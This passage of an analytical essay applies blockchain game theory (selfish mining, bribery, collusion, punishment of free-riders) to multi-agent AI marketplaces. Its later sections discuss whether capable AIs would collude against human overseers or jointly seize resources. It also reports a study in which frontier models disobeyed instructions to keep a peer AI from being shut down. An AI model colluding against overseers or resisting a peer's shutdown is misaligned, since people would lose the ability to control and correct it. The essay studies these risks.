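In 2025, the blockchain project Qubic tried selfish mining on Monero, a digital currency designed for privacy. It first attracted miners by paying them more. According to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025), Qubic's share of Monero's computing power rose from under 2 percent in May to a peak of over 27 percent before the end of July. An analyst quoted in the article warned that miners might "voluntarily surrender the network" for a better deal. As in Eyal and Sirer's argument, miners went where the pay was higher, but the extra pay came from Qubic's own token, not from profits made by hiding blocks.

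In August, Qubic announced that it had taken over 51 percent of Monero's computing power. Its press release, which the National Law Review published as *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"*, presented this as proof that economic incentives decide who has power in such systems.

Lee and Kim (2025) found a much smaller share in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero hides who mined each block, so they combined records from Monero's network, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data collected by Monero users, and keys that Qubic released each week to identify its own rewards. Qubic mined an average of 23.4 percent of blocks over the whole campaign, and 28.3 percent during ten periods of apparent selfish mining. Its share passed half in some hours, but never over a full day or week. Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour, so luck could explain a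 single hour above half. In a separate analysis, *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe also doubted that Qubic ever had more than 35 percent of the mining power.

Qubic earned less by hiding blocks than it would have by mining honestly. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so g was close to zero. With 28.3 percent of the power, the formula predicts 24.6 percent of the rewards, and Qubic earned 25.8 percent. Lee and Kim's counts imply that Qubic lost about 25 percent of its own blocks during the ten periods, while the other miners lost about 15 percent of theirs. Some of Qubic's losses came from clumsiness, since in at least eleven cases it mined two rival blocks on top of the same earlier one and so competed with itself.

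Monero adjusts its difficulty much faster than Bitcoin, so the puzzles became easier soon after each period. Lee and Kim estimate that Qubic gained about 462 extra blocks from this. Over the ten periods and the gaps after them, it still got only 11,045 blocks, 4 percent fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from following the rules.

This fits the theory, since Qubic was below the one-third threshold. But premise 4 is meant to explain why a minority would not break the rules, and Qubic broke them anyway. Lee and Kim suggest that it may have valued the publicity, and mention attacks meant to weaken a rival currency. Prices show no lasting benefit of either kind. Between August 1 and October 17, Monero's price fell by 1 percent and the price of Qubic's token fell by 43 percent. However, a defector can be wrong about what will be profitable, or want something other than the rewards the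 rules offer, and the others still suffer. ForkLog reported that Monero's network had to replace 18 blocks in a row in September. By Nakamoto's calculation, a payee would have to wait for 24 blocks to be reasonably safe from an attacker with 30 percent of the mining power.

Monero's users tried to enforce the rules themselves. They intercepted messages on Qubic's network, used them to reconstruct its hidden blocks, and tried to publish the blocks before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, then changed the encryption several times after observers recovered the key. Later it withheld part of each block's contents until publication, so that nobody could reconstruct a block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the users' efforts had any effect on Qubic's rewards. The honest miners had over 70 percent of the mining power and knew who was breaking the rules, but they had no way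 to punish Qubic under Monero's rules, which required them to accept its branch if it was longer.

### Which AI settings resemble mining

Selfish mining works for four reasons. Miners earn a share of a fixed total, so a rival's loss is their gain. They can hide finished work without losing it. They compete in a race where only one version of the chain counts. And the attacker can make others waste more of their work than it wastes of its own.

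The first feature can arise from an ordinary choice about how to pay AI agents. Suppose a company employs 100 agents, each of which would normally deliver ten usable results a month. Ten of them spoil 30% of the other agents' results and lose 10% of their own in the process. If the company divides $100,000 a month in proportion to usable results, each defector's income rises from $1,000 to $1,250, and each honest agent's falls to about $972. If the company instead pays $100 per usable result, each defector earns only $900, less than the $1,000 it would have earned without the sabotage. Paying per result removes this reason for sabotage, but the company's total bill will vary.

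A joint research project could have all four features. Suppose many agents are working on one long proof, and the rules require them to post each intermediate result as soon as they have it. The project uses one version of each step and divides a fixed budget among the agents whose versions it uses. An agent that has proved a step can withhold it, build on it, and publish a longer chain of results when a rival posts the same step. The rival's work is then worth nothing, and so is any work others have built on it that doesn't fit the longer version. Cheating did waste honest agents' work in a swarm of Google DeepMind agents described in a later section.

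The kettle marketplace is less similar. Sellers compete for the same customers, so one seller's gain may be another's loss. But a false claim has to be public to work, and no rule makes honest sellers discard their kettles when a defector advertises a faster one. Lying may still be profitable because customers believe it, but the marketplace can remove that profit with a fine. If a false claim earns a seller an extra $100 and there is an even chance of detection, a fine of more than $200 makes honesty the better choice on average. Bitcoin has no such fine. A block that a pool has hidden is still valid when the pool publishes it, and the pool can publish it under a new address.

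Most norms also have no equivalent of the longest-chain rule, which lets selfish miners exploit honest miners' obedience. Once 67 of 100 agents have signed a conviction under a quorum rule, nobody can overturn it by revealing a longer list of hidden votes. The thresholds for selfish mining therefore can't be used to estimate how many defectors a marketplace can tolerate. The one-third threshold at g = 0 comes from the odds in a race between two branches, while the one-third limit on Byzantine agents has a different origin and applies even if they gain nothing by lying.

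But voting can have its own incentive problem. Buterin discusses SchellingCoin, a scheme that pays voters for siding with the majority, and argues that mining can be seen the same way, since miners earn a reward only if their block ends up on the winning branch. If the marketplace paid a dollar to every voter on the winning side, a rational seller that expected an acquittal would vote to acquit even if it had proof of guilt, because the payment would depend on matching the majority, whether or not the verdict was true.

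Buterin's remedy is to let a voter challenge the result by putting down a large deposit, say 50 times the normal payment. The system then splits into two versions, one for each answer, and users decide which to keep using. If the majority was wrong and users abandon its version, the challenger gains 55 times the normal payment. If the majority was right, the challenger loses 60 times the payment. A rational voter therefore does best by voting truthfully, but only if users outside the vote can tell which version is correct.

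A majority that keeps the rules today is therefore not enough. Keeping the rules must also pay at least as well as the best way of breaking them. If 60 of the 90 norm-keeping sellers follow the norm only while it is in their interest, and they learn of a profitable way to cheat, the split changes from 90 against 10 to 30 against 70. The defectors need no false accounts and do not have to buy a majority. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) treats the cost of buying one as a limit on the security of blockchains.

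The most profitable way to break the rules can be hard to find. Eyal and Sirer's remedy seemed to protect against any attacker with less than a quarter of the mining power, until Sapirshtein and colleagues used an algorithm to search for better attacks and found some that profit with less. Capable AI agents could run such searches on a marketplace's rules, so its designers would do well to run them first. They would also need to test groups of attackers, because both papers' thresholds assume that there is only one attacker and that all other miners follow the rules.

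## Collusion and bribery

In a simple vote, the ten defectors in the marketplace win if 41 of the other ninety sellers join them. The defectors could offer these sellers money, favourable votes in later cases, or a share of a removed competitor's customers. Premise 5 is that no such offer wins the defectors a majority. It holds only if agents fail to collude, that is, to coordinate for their own benefit against the rules or interests of the wider group.

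Blockchains depend on a similar premise, that each participant acts independently on its own view of the system. *I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018) calls this "uncoordinated choice". A blockchain is insecure when enough participants act together, even if none of them has more than a few percent of the votes.

### Why a rational majority is unstable

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, divide a dollar by majority vote. Whatever division they choose, some pair can overturn it:

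1. At least one agent, say A, gets a positive amount x.
2. B and C can outvote A and take x/2 more each, leaving A with nothing.

Buterin (2020), in *Coordination, Good and Bad*, gives an example of how this can go on.

| Round | A | B | C | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | A and C |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | B and C |

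In game theory, the *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for its members. In this game the core is empty.

Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose the 100 sellers vote on how to share $100,000 a month that the marketplace spends on advertising. An equal split gives each seller $1,000. If 51 sellers vote to share the money among themselves, each gets about $1,961. The other 49 can then break up this coalition by offering two of its members $3,000 each, which leaves about $1,918 for each of the 49.

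Sellers can also profit from enforcement, because a removed seller's customers go elsewhere. If they were rational, 51 of the 100 sellers could gain by falsely convicting the other 49 of making false claims. Honest sellers would refuse to take part, so this coalition cannot form if at least 50 sellers are honest. But if only 30 are honest, the other 70 are enough to form one. Premise 5 therefore requires a majority that would keep the rules even at a loss.

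When the core is empty, some coalition could always gain, but it may not form. Buterin points out that its would-be members may have scruples, quarrel over the proceeds or fear that one of them will talk, and that everyone else may retaliate. The miners of Ethereum, a large blockchain, can easily agree to raise the limit on how much computation a block may contain. Buterin argues that they could not attack the blockchain as easily, even though an attack might need no more coordination.

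### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

A Nash equilibrium, the usual test of stability in game theory, guarantees only that no agent can gain by deviating alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which agents can still gain by deviating together. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets 1 point. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 points each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player that switches alone loses its point. But any two players can double their score by switching together.

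Amitanand Aiyer and colleagues went further in 2005 with a model of services that many parties run jointly. It divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones, where "altruistic" means much the same as "honest" does in the marketplace. A service that meets the model's standard keeps working when a limited number of participants are Byzantine and the rest are rational, because each rational participant does best by following the protocol. The guarantee assumes that rational participants decide separately, so it doesn't cover those that deviate as a group.

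In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a standard that includes groups. It has two parts:

- An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating.
- It is *t-immune* if agents that don't deviate are no worse off when up to t others do, whatever those others' reasons.

An equilibrium that is both k-resilient and t-immune is (k,t)-robust. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, because no single agent can gain by deviating, but a deviation may still harm the others. Halpern illustrates the difference between resilience and immunity with a negotiation. If everyone stays at the table, each gets 2 points. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but a single agent that leaves by mistake reduces everyone else's payoff to zero. In the marketplace, resilience would mean that a coalition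 of sellers can't profit from rigging a verdict, and immunity would mean that a few erratic voters can't get an innocent seller removed.

Many games have no such equilibrium beyond the (1,0) case. Some of these games do have one if the agents have a mediator, a trusted party that collects private messages and tells each agent what to do. Abraham and colleagues worked out when the agents can replace the mediator by messaging each other. If ten of 100 agents are Byzantine, their conditions allow rational coalitions of the following sizes.

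| What the agents have | Condition | Largest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 23 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | n > 2k + 3t | 34 |
| A channel that reaches everyone at once* | n > 2k + 2t | 39 |
| Encryption* | n > k + 3t | 69 |
| Encryption and a list of everyone's public keys* | n > k + t | 89 |

*In these cases, a coalition may still gain a very small amount by deviating.*

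A punishment strategy is a plan that leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t agents refuse to carry it out. The threat of punishment deters the coalition from deviating. In the marketplace, agents might refuse to trade with anyone for a month, which would hurt honest sellers as much as cheats.

The conditions show only when agents can do without a mediator and keep whatever stability the game had with one. If an honest operator divides the advertising money exactly as the majority votes, a coalition of 51 can take all of it, and it could still do so if a protocol replaced the operator. The last row therefore doesn't mean that the marketplace could tolerate 89 colluders.

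### A bribe that costs nothing

An ordinary bribe can be cheap because each voter bears only part of the harm. Suppose that acquitting a cheat costs each of the other ninety sellers $20 in lost sales, or $1,800 in total. A seller that thinks its vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the case expects to lose $2 by voting to acquit. The cheat can buy all 41 votes it needs for $3 each, or $123 in total. Buterin argues that voting systems that let people sell their votes therefore quickly turn into rule by the rich.

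*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, found by Andrew Miller, that can cost even less. It works against SchellingCoin and similar schemes. P is the normal payment for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small amount on top. Suppose the marketplace sets P at a dollar, and a guilty seller promises that, if convicted, they will pay $1.10 to everyone who voted to acquit them. A voter's income is then as follows.

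| | You vote "guilty" | You vote "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "guilty" | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Most others vote "innocent" | $0 | $1.00 |

Voting "innocent" pays more whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. If all the voters are rational, they all acquit. The seller then owes nothing, because the promise applied only if the voters convicted.

This works only if the voters believe the promise. The seller can deposit the money with a trusted third party or in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. A deposit of $53.90 is enough, because if 51 of the 100 sellers voted to convict, at most 49 could claim $1.10 each. The voters don't have to expect an acquittal, since the seller bears the risk that the plan fails.

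Enough honest voters can defeat the bribe. If 60 sellers are honest and know the truth, they convict the cheat, which then owes up to $44 to the other 40. If only 30 are honest, the cheat wins the vote 70 to 30 and keeps its money.

Buterin extends the argument to mining. At the time, a block on the winning branch earned 25 bitcoins. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mined on the attacker's branch, payable only if that branch lost. Rational miners would join, so the branch would win and the attacker would again pay nothing. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin had survived despite this flaw, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt their chances. A marketplace may survive for the same reason, but its security would then depend on honesty rather than on the payments.

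Several defences make the attack harder:

- **Deposits.** Each voter could put down $500 and lose it by ending up in the minority of a close vote. The seller would then have to promise more than $501 per vote and show that it could pay about $24,500 in total. But if the voters believe the promise, it still pays nothing. Deposits also penalise an honest voter who is right when the majority is wrong.
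- **Later rounds.** A second vote could decide who deserves payment for the first, a third vote could do the same for the second, and so on. The attacker would have to corrupt every round. But if it really pays to corrupt one distant round, voters in earlier rounds will expect this and go along with it too.
- **Splitting the vote.** The voters could agree that 51 of them will convict and 49 will acquit. The cheat would lose and have to pay the 49, so together the voters would earn $104.90 instead of $100. However, each of the 51 would earn more by switching, and if they all switch, the cheat wins for free.
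- **Secret ballots.** If voters can't prove how they voted, a briber doesn't know whom to pay. The votes have to stay secret permanently. Sealing them only until the count, which would reduce the pressure to conform, leaves a record that a briber can check.

Secret ballots look the most promising, but a seller's owner could still let the briber operate the agent while it votes. Secret ballots also conflict with another of Buterin's recommendations, that those who approve a bad decision should be penalized more than those who opposed it. To impose that penalty, somebody has to know how each agent voted, and the marketplace would have to trust whoever holds the records.

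### When an invitation is enough

Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, prove that rational participants may join an attack on a blockchain without a bribe, after reading a single public message. Suppose that 100 nodes with equal voting power each earn 1 percent of the rewards, and that the blockchain needs just over two thirds of the nodes to keep running. One node posts an invitation. Once 67 nodes have signed up, they ignore all messages from the other 33 and share all the rewards, which raises each member's share to about 1.5 percent.

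A node loses nothing by signing up if the plan attracts too few members, because everyone then carries on as before, but it may lose all its income if it stays out and the plan succeeds. Yeo and Zhang show that signing up is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no node can gain by departing from its strategy at any stage while the others follow theirs. Nodes also have no reason to lie about their voting power when they join.

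The proof assumes that all nodes are rational, but in this example 34 honest nodes would be enough to prevent the attack by refusing to join. The proof also assumes that the currency keeps its value as long as the number of excluded nodes stays below a known limit. This second assumption seems optimistic because the attack starts with a public invitation, so the victims can read it and warn the currency's users.

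The attackers' only method is refusing to deal with certain other nodes. Honest sellers in the marketplace would use the same method against cheats, and a rule that lets 67 sellers exclude ten liars may also let them exclude 33 competitors.

The victims of such a takeover may be able to leave. When a group took control of voting on the blockchain Steem, other users started a copy, called Hive, and deleted most of the coins that had voted for the takeover. Buterin calls this counter-coordination. Anyone can easily copy a blockchain's software and records, so the hard part is persuading enough users to move at the same time. The excluded sellers could copy the marketplace's software just as easily, but they would also have to bring the customers with them.

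### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience with businesses that collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups the usual measures against collusion into sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and looks for equivalents for AI agents.

Sanctions can work on agents that learn from rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simulated platforms learned to keep prices high without any agreement to do so. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced this collusion, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it. But a price rule can also punish a seller whose costs are high. In Buterin's example, three sellers would charge between $5 and $10 independently and between $8 and $13 if they colluded,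 so a price of $8.75 is consistent with either. Similarly, an observer can't tell from a vote to acquit whether the voter believed the seller or took a bribe.

An operator can also take away an agent's tools, restrict its contacts or remove it. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers can get round these measures by releasing the agent under a new identity, and that harsh penalties may discourage useful cooperation.

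Informers provide evidence of collusion that prices and votes can't. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms give immunity to the first AI agent that reports a collusive scheme and hands over its records, and less protection to later informers, so that each member fears another will report it first.

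Suppose the 51 sellers that took over the advertising money expect to keep it for a year, gaining about $11,500 each in total. A $5,000 reward for informing would not tempt a rational member that trusts the other 50 to keep quiet, but it would tempt one that expects another member to report this month. Large coalitions are more vulnerable. If each of the 51 members independently has a 2 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. If all 51 are copies of one model that make the same choice, the chance is only 2 percent.

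Market designers try to make collusion unprofitable from the start. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection, whereas in an open auction they can see it happen and punish the member at once. New competitors can help too. Until 2012, France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans, but the arrival of a fourth, Free Mobile, led all three to launch low-cost brands. Admitting new sellers may likewise break up a cartel in the marketplace, as long as they aren't extra accounts run by its existing members.

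### Would capable AIs collude?

Drexler and Yudkowsky's dispute over premise 5 is about AIs far more capable than people. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler considers groups of AIs that answer questions and make plans for people who don't trust any one of them. Several different systems propose plans, others look for flaws, and people choose among the plans. A deceptive plan succeeds only if all the critics keep quiet.

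According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar agents that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, can observe one another's actions, and don't need everyone to take part. It also helps if they all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and often have other reasons to. For example, varied critics find more errors, and models that start each case afresh give more stable results. Drexler is arguing against the claim that advanced AIs will inevitably collude, so one workable design would be enough to refute it.

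Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare the plan to a city of quarrelling sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children can play the factions off against each other for a while, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this could last.

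Both sides are discussing AIs that may have their own goals, so their disagreement matters most for the marketplace if the ninety norm-keepers are mainly rational. The disagreement depends on four questions.

AIs with different goals can still gain from colluding. Suppose that two AIs each expect to control 1 percent of the world's resources if people remain in charge, and 50 percent if the two seize everything and split it. Both prefer the split, even if neither cares what the other wants. Only agents whose interests are exactly opposed have nothing to bargain over. This limits Drexler's proposal to mix systems with different histories and opposed tasks, so that one system succeeds by exposing another. Opposed tasks help only if the system meant to expose the other cares more about its task than about what it could gain from a deal. Similar values do make collusion easier, and copies of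 one model may have no reason to inform on one another.

Pairs in the majority game keep breaking up because the players can't make binding promises. In round 3, A abandons B for a better deal with C. If A and B could bind themselves to their even split, it would last, and C would get nothing. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or build a new AI together to represent them. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trick.

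This is a prediction about future AIs, but smart contracts can already make some promises binding, as the P + epsilon bribe illustrates. These contracts work only for things that software can check. For example, a contract can pay for a recorded vote, but it can't easily verify that nobody has spoken to the operator in private.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs wouldn't need special methods of building trust. It compares them to colonial powers that hate each other but still divide up a territory at the expense of its inhabitants. The powers negotiate with each other constantly and with the inhabitants only occasionally, so each can use the inhabitants' offers as a bargaining chip against its rival. A commenter replies that AIs partly sympathetic to humanity might ally with people instead, as the Allies joined forces in the Second World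 War. Such sympathy is more likely if developers have at least partly succeeded in making some AIs safe.

**Will informers keep their rewards?** In Drexler's design, a single critic can expose a plot, so the reward only has to tempt one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that rewards stop working once the AIs can seize whatever people would use to pay informers. They expect the temptation to be greatest when AIs are about to help people build an AI that would keep people in charge permanently, since the helpers would never get another chance. In the marketplace, the $5,000 reward still gives sellers a reason to inform as long as the operator can protect its money and its informers.

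Cartels last longer when their members meet repeatedly and can punish a traitor later. Drexler's systems would decide each case separately, with no memory of the previous one, so they could not return favours or take revenge. The sellers in the marketplace vote on case after case and can see the verdicts. Wiping the sellers' memories would weaken cartels, but it would also make the sellers forget who had cheated. Memory matters less in the situation that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because a coalition that can take everything at once doesn't need its members to cooperate afterwards.

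Drexler's case is strongest for a closed system whose operator chooses the models, controls what each one can see and can replace any of them. It offers little support for premise 5 in an open marketplace, where owners choose the models, sellers talk freely and 51 votes are enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that people couldn't rely on rewards to control AIs more powerful than themselves, but their argument applies much less to sellers that still depend on an operator for income.

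### Models that protect their peers

An agent may also side with another without a bribe or an agreement. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would disobey instructions to protect another AI from being shut down. The models learned about their past dealings with the other AI, but nobody asked them to protect it. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected the other AI in some cases. The rate reached 99 percent in some tests with a cooperative peer. Models also protected peers that they recognised as uncooperative, though less often.

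*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected peers more often when they had worked well together. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning made Gemini more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. In a family of Qwen models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, larger models tended to protect peers less, though the decline was uneven.

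The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, the rates for humans and AIs did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the idea that the models were loyal to AIs as a group.

The tests provide little evidence about whether AIs can organise a conspiracy, because only one agent had to act and its peer did nothing in return. But the results are a problem for a marketplace where sellers judge one another, because a voter that has worked well with an accused seller may acquit it despite the evidence. Removing bribes would not change that. The operator could instead keep the seller's name out of the case file, or choose voters that have never dealt with the seller.

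### Coordination to punish and coordination to collude

Many sellers have to share evidence, agree on a verdict and act together to remove a cheat. A cartel needs the same abilities to remove an honest competitor. Buterin notes that coordination can let people solve shared problems, let some of them take power from the rest, and let the victims fight back. Making coordination easier in general may therefore help cheats as much as it helps those trying to stop them.

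Restrictions have the same drawback. A ban on private messages between sellers would make bribery harder, but it would also stop a seller from quietly warning others about a cheat that might retaliate. A ban on joint boycotts would protect innocent sellers from a cartel, but it would also prevent sellers from punishing a cheat together. Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem for AI agents.

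Separating the roles of seller and voter can help the honest side more than the colluders. Voters with no listings of their own gain no customers by removing a seller, so the 51 votes needed to convict an innocent seller would have to come from agents with nothing to gain directly. Buterin recommends dividing functions between different groups for this reason. However, an accused seller could still try to bribe the voters, who would also have less reason than its competitors to spend time and money finding out whether it had lied.

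## Why agents would pay the cost of punishing

Some seller has to buy a kettle, time it and file a report before anyone can vote on whether it boils in ten seconds. According to the first half of premise 6, honest agents will take on this expense and work. Honest sellers will do so if the rules require it, but if reporting is optional, they may leave it to others. Rational sellers will leave it to others whenever reporting isn't worth it to them.

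### The public goods game

Economists study this problem with the public goods game, which Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted to test language models. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all agents, whatever each put in. With N agents, an endowment e, contributions c₁ to c_N and a multiplier α between 1 and N, agent i ends the round with:

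π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c₁ + … + c_N)/N

In a group of four, an agent gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes. If all four contribute their 20 tokens, each ends with 32. If one keeps its tokens, it ends with 44 and the others with 24, so the defector gains 12 and the other three lose 8 each. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20.

Now suppose agents can punish one another after seeing the contributions, and each token spent on punishment removes 3 from its target. Spending four tokens would only cancel the defector's gain of 12. Five is the minimum that deters defection, because it leaves the defector with 29 tokens instead of the 32 it would have had by contributing.

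If the game ends after this round, nobody gains by spending those five tokens. If it continues and the punishment works, an honest agent that pays all five gets 8 back in the next round, but it would do better if another agent paid. Each of the three can therefore wait for the other two. This is second-order free-riding, which means keeping a norm while leaving others to enforce it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit.

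The temptation to wait for others to punish is stronger in large groups. With 100 agents and the same multiplier, a defector gains 19.68 tokens, so deterring it takes seven tokens. Once the defector starts contributing, each of the other agents gains only 0.32 tokens a round, so an agent that paid for the punishment alone would need 22 rounds to recover what it spent.

### Punishing those who don't punish

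In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed also punishing anyone who sees a violation and ignores it, a rule he called a metanorm. Galan and Izquierdo describe and rerun his computer model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). The model has 20 agents. When one defects, it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Agents differ in boldness (how readily they defect) and vengefulness (how readily they punish). After every four rounds, the traits of the most successful agents spread.

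When agents aren't punished for ignoring defections, vengeful agents tend to be replaced by those that leave the punishing to others, and bold agents then take over. Axelrod next added a metanorm, which let agents give up 2 points to take 9 from anyone they saw ignoring a defection. The norm against defecting became established in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed. Once agents rarely defect, hardly anybody sees the few defections that remain, so an agent that sees one and ignores it is unlikely to be punished. Vengefulness declines, and eventually defecting becomes worthwhile again. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for not punishing and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered these smaller values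 more realistic, since people may grumble at a latecomer but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain.

Raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs. More agents defected, so there were more chances to catch agents that failed to punish defectors. A marketplace could get the same benefit without the extra cheating by planting false claims of its own and checking who reports them. It could also assign each suspicious listing to a particular seller, so that everyone would know who failed to act.

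In Axelrod's model, an agent that readily punishes defectors also readily punishes non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents that kept the norm but never enforced it would do better than the enforcers. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results and did not find that the link was necessary.

### Reputation

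An agent may lose nothing by punishing a defector if the punishment is refusing to help. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) proves that a community whose members keep changing partners can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member has a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) works out when helping is worthwhile in a simple case. Agents meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The two never meet again, but the donor will be the recipient in its next meeting. Suppose donors help only agents with a clean record. A donor that helps loses c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth γb today, where γ is the weight it gives to the next round. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ is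 at least c/b. For example, if helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5, γ must be at least 0.2. Refusing to help a known cheat saves the donor a point, so it has no reason to leave the punishing to others.

This solution has conditions of its own:

- The record must distinguish refusing a cheat from refusing an honest partner. Otherwise, agents that punish cheats will lose their own good name.
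- The game must not have a known last round. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first. An agent created for a single task is in this position unless its reputation passes to its owner.
- Somebody has to tell the others what happened. Zhu and colleagues prove that if only the two participants know, all self-interested donors refuse.
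- The punishers must have something to withhold. Kettle sellers don't need much from one another, so customers and suppliers would have to do most of the refusing.

### Punishing only when enough others join

People seldom punish alone. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) cites field studies in which people first gossip about an offender and act only once most of the group considers punishment legitimate. In experiments where people can't coordinate, the costs to punishers and their targets often exceed the benefits. In the four-agent game, for example, one defection costs the group 12 tokens in total, while punishing it costs the punishers 5 and the defector 15. Punishment therefore leaves the group better off only if it prevents at least two later defections.

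In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, members of a group of 18 can announce, at a cost, that they are willing to punish. Those who do so punish only if enough others have made the same announcement. Punishing then costs each of the n punishers k/n², where k is the cost of punishing alone. With four punishers, the cost is a sixteenth of k each, or a quarter of k in total.

Suppose the threshold for punishment is four willing members. If exactly four are willing, none of them can leave the job to the others, because punishment would stop and cooperation would end. With five or more, each would do better by dropping out. With three or fewer, they lose by announcing their willingness and get nothing in return. These effects can balance, so that punishers survive alongside members who cooperate only because the punishers are there. Second-order free-riders can enter the population, but they replace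 other non-punishers and leave the number of punishers about the same. With a threshold of four, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds make possible.

Getting punishment started is harder, because a population without punishers is also stable. A lone punisher would lose something by announcing its willingness to punish, and nobody would join it. In the paper's main examples, punishers could spread from small numbers only when cooperation produced four times what cooperators gave up, the threshold was low, and group members were slightly related, so that punishers met one another more often than by chance.

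AI agents could replace announcements with binding pledges. In the four-agent game, the three honest agents could each commit two tokens through a smart contract that spends them only if all three commit. An agent that withdrew would save two tokens but lose eight in every round the defector continued. With 100 agents, seven could pledge one token each and recover it within four rounds. But the other 92 would get the same benefit without pledging, so every agent would prefer to let others pledge.

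Defectors can also pledge to retaliate together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume that a heavily outnumbered target will rarely hurt its punishers. A later paper disputes their conclusion in its title, *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014). Ten sellers that jointly retaliate against anyone who reports them could make reporting much riskier.

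### Punishment can sustain almost any norm

Each of these solutions can also enforce a bad norm. Suppose a rule requires every agent to destroy 10 of its 20 tokens each round. An agent that disobeys saves 10 tokens but loses 12 if the others spend four on punishing it. If agents that fail to punish also lose more than they would have spent on punishing, each agent does best by destroying its tokens and punishing any agent that doesn't, even though all of them would be better off without the rule.

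According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other effects, and that historical accident decides which behaviour a group ends up enforcing. Reliable enforcement is therefore no evidence that a norm is worth having. The paper also describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense, and enforced this norm effectively by punishing price cuts with temporary price wars.

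Punishers may also choose the wrong targets. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles cite experiments, including one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published in 2008, in which people sometimes punished members who had cooperated. This undermines deterrence, because punishment discourages defection only if defectors expect to lose more from it than contributors do. If a contributor in the four-agent game is just as likely as a defector to lose 15 tokens, an agent again gains 12 tokens by defecting. An agent might punish contributors by mistake or to weaken a competitor.

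### Do language models pay to punish?

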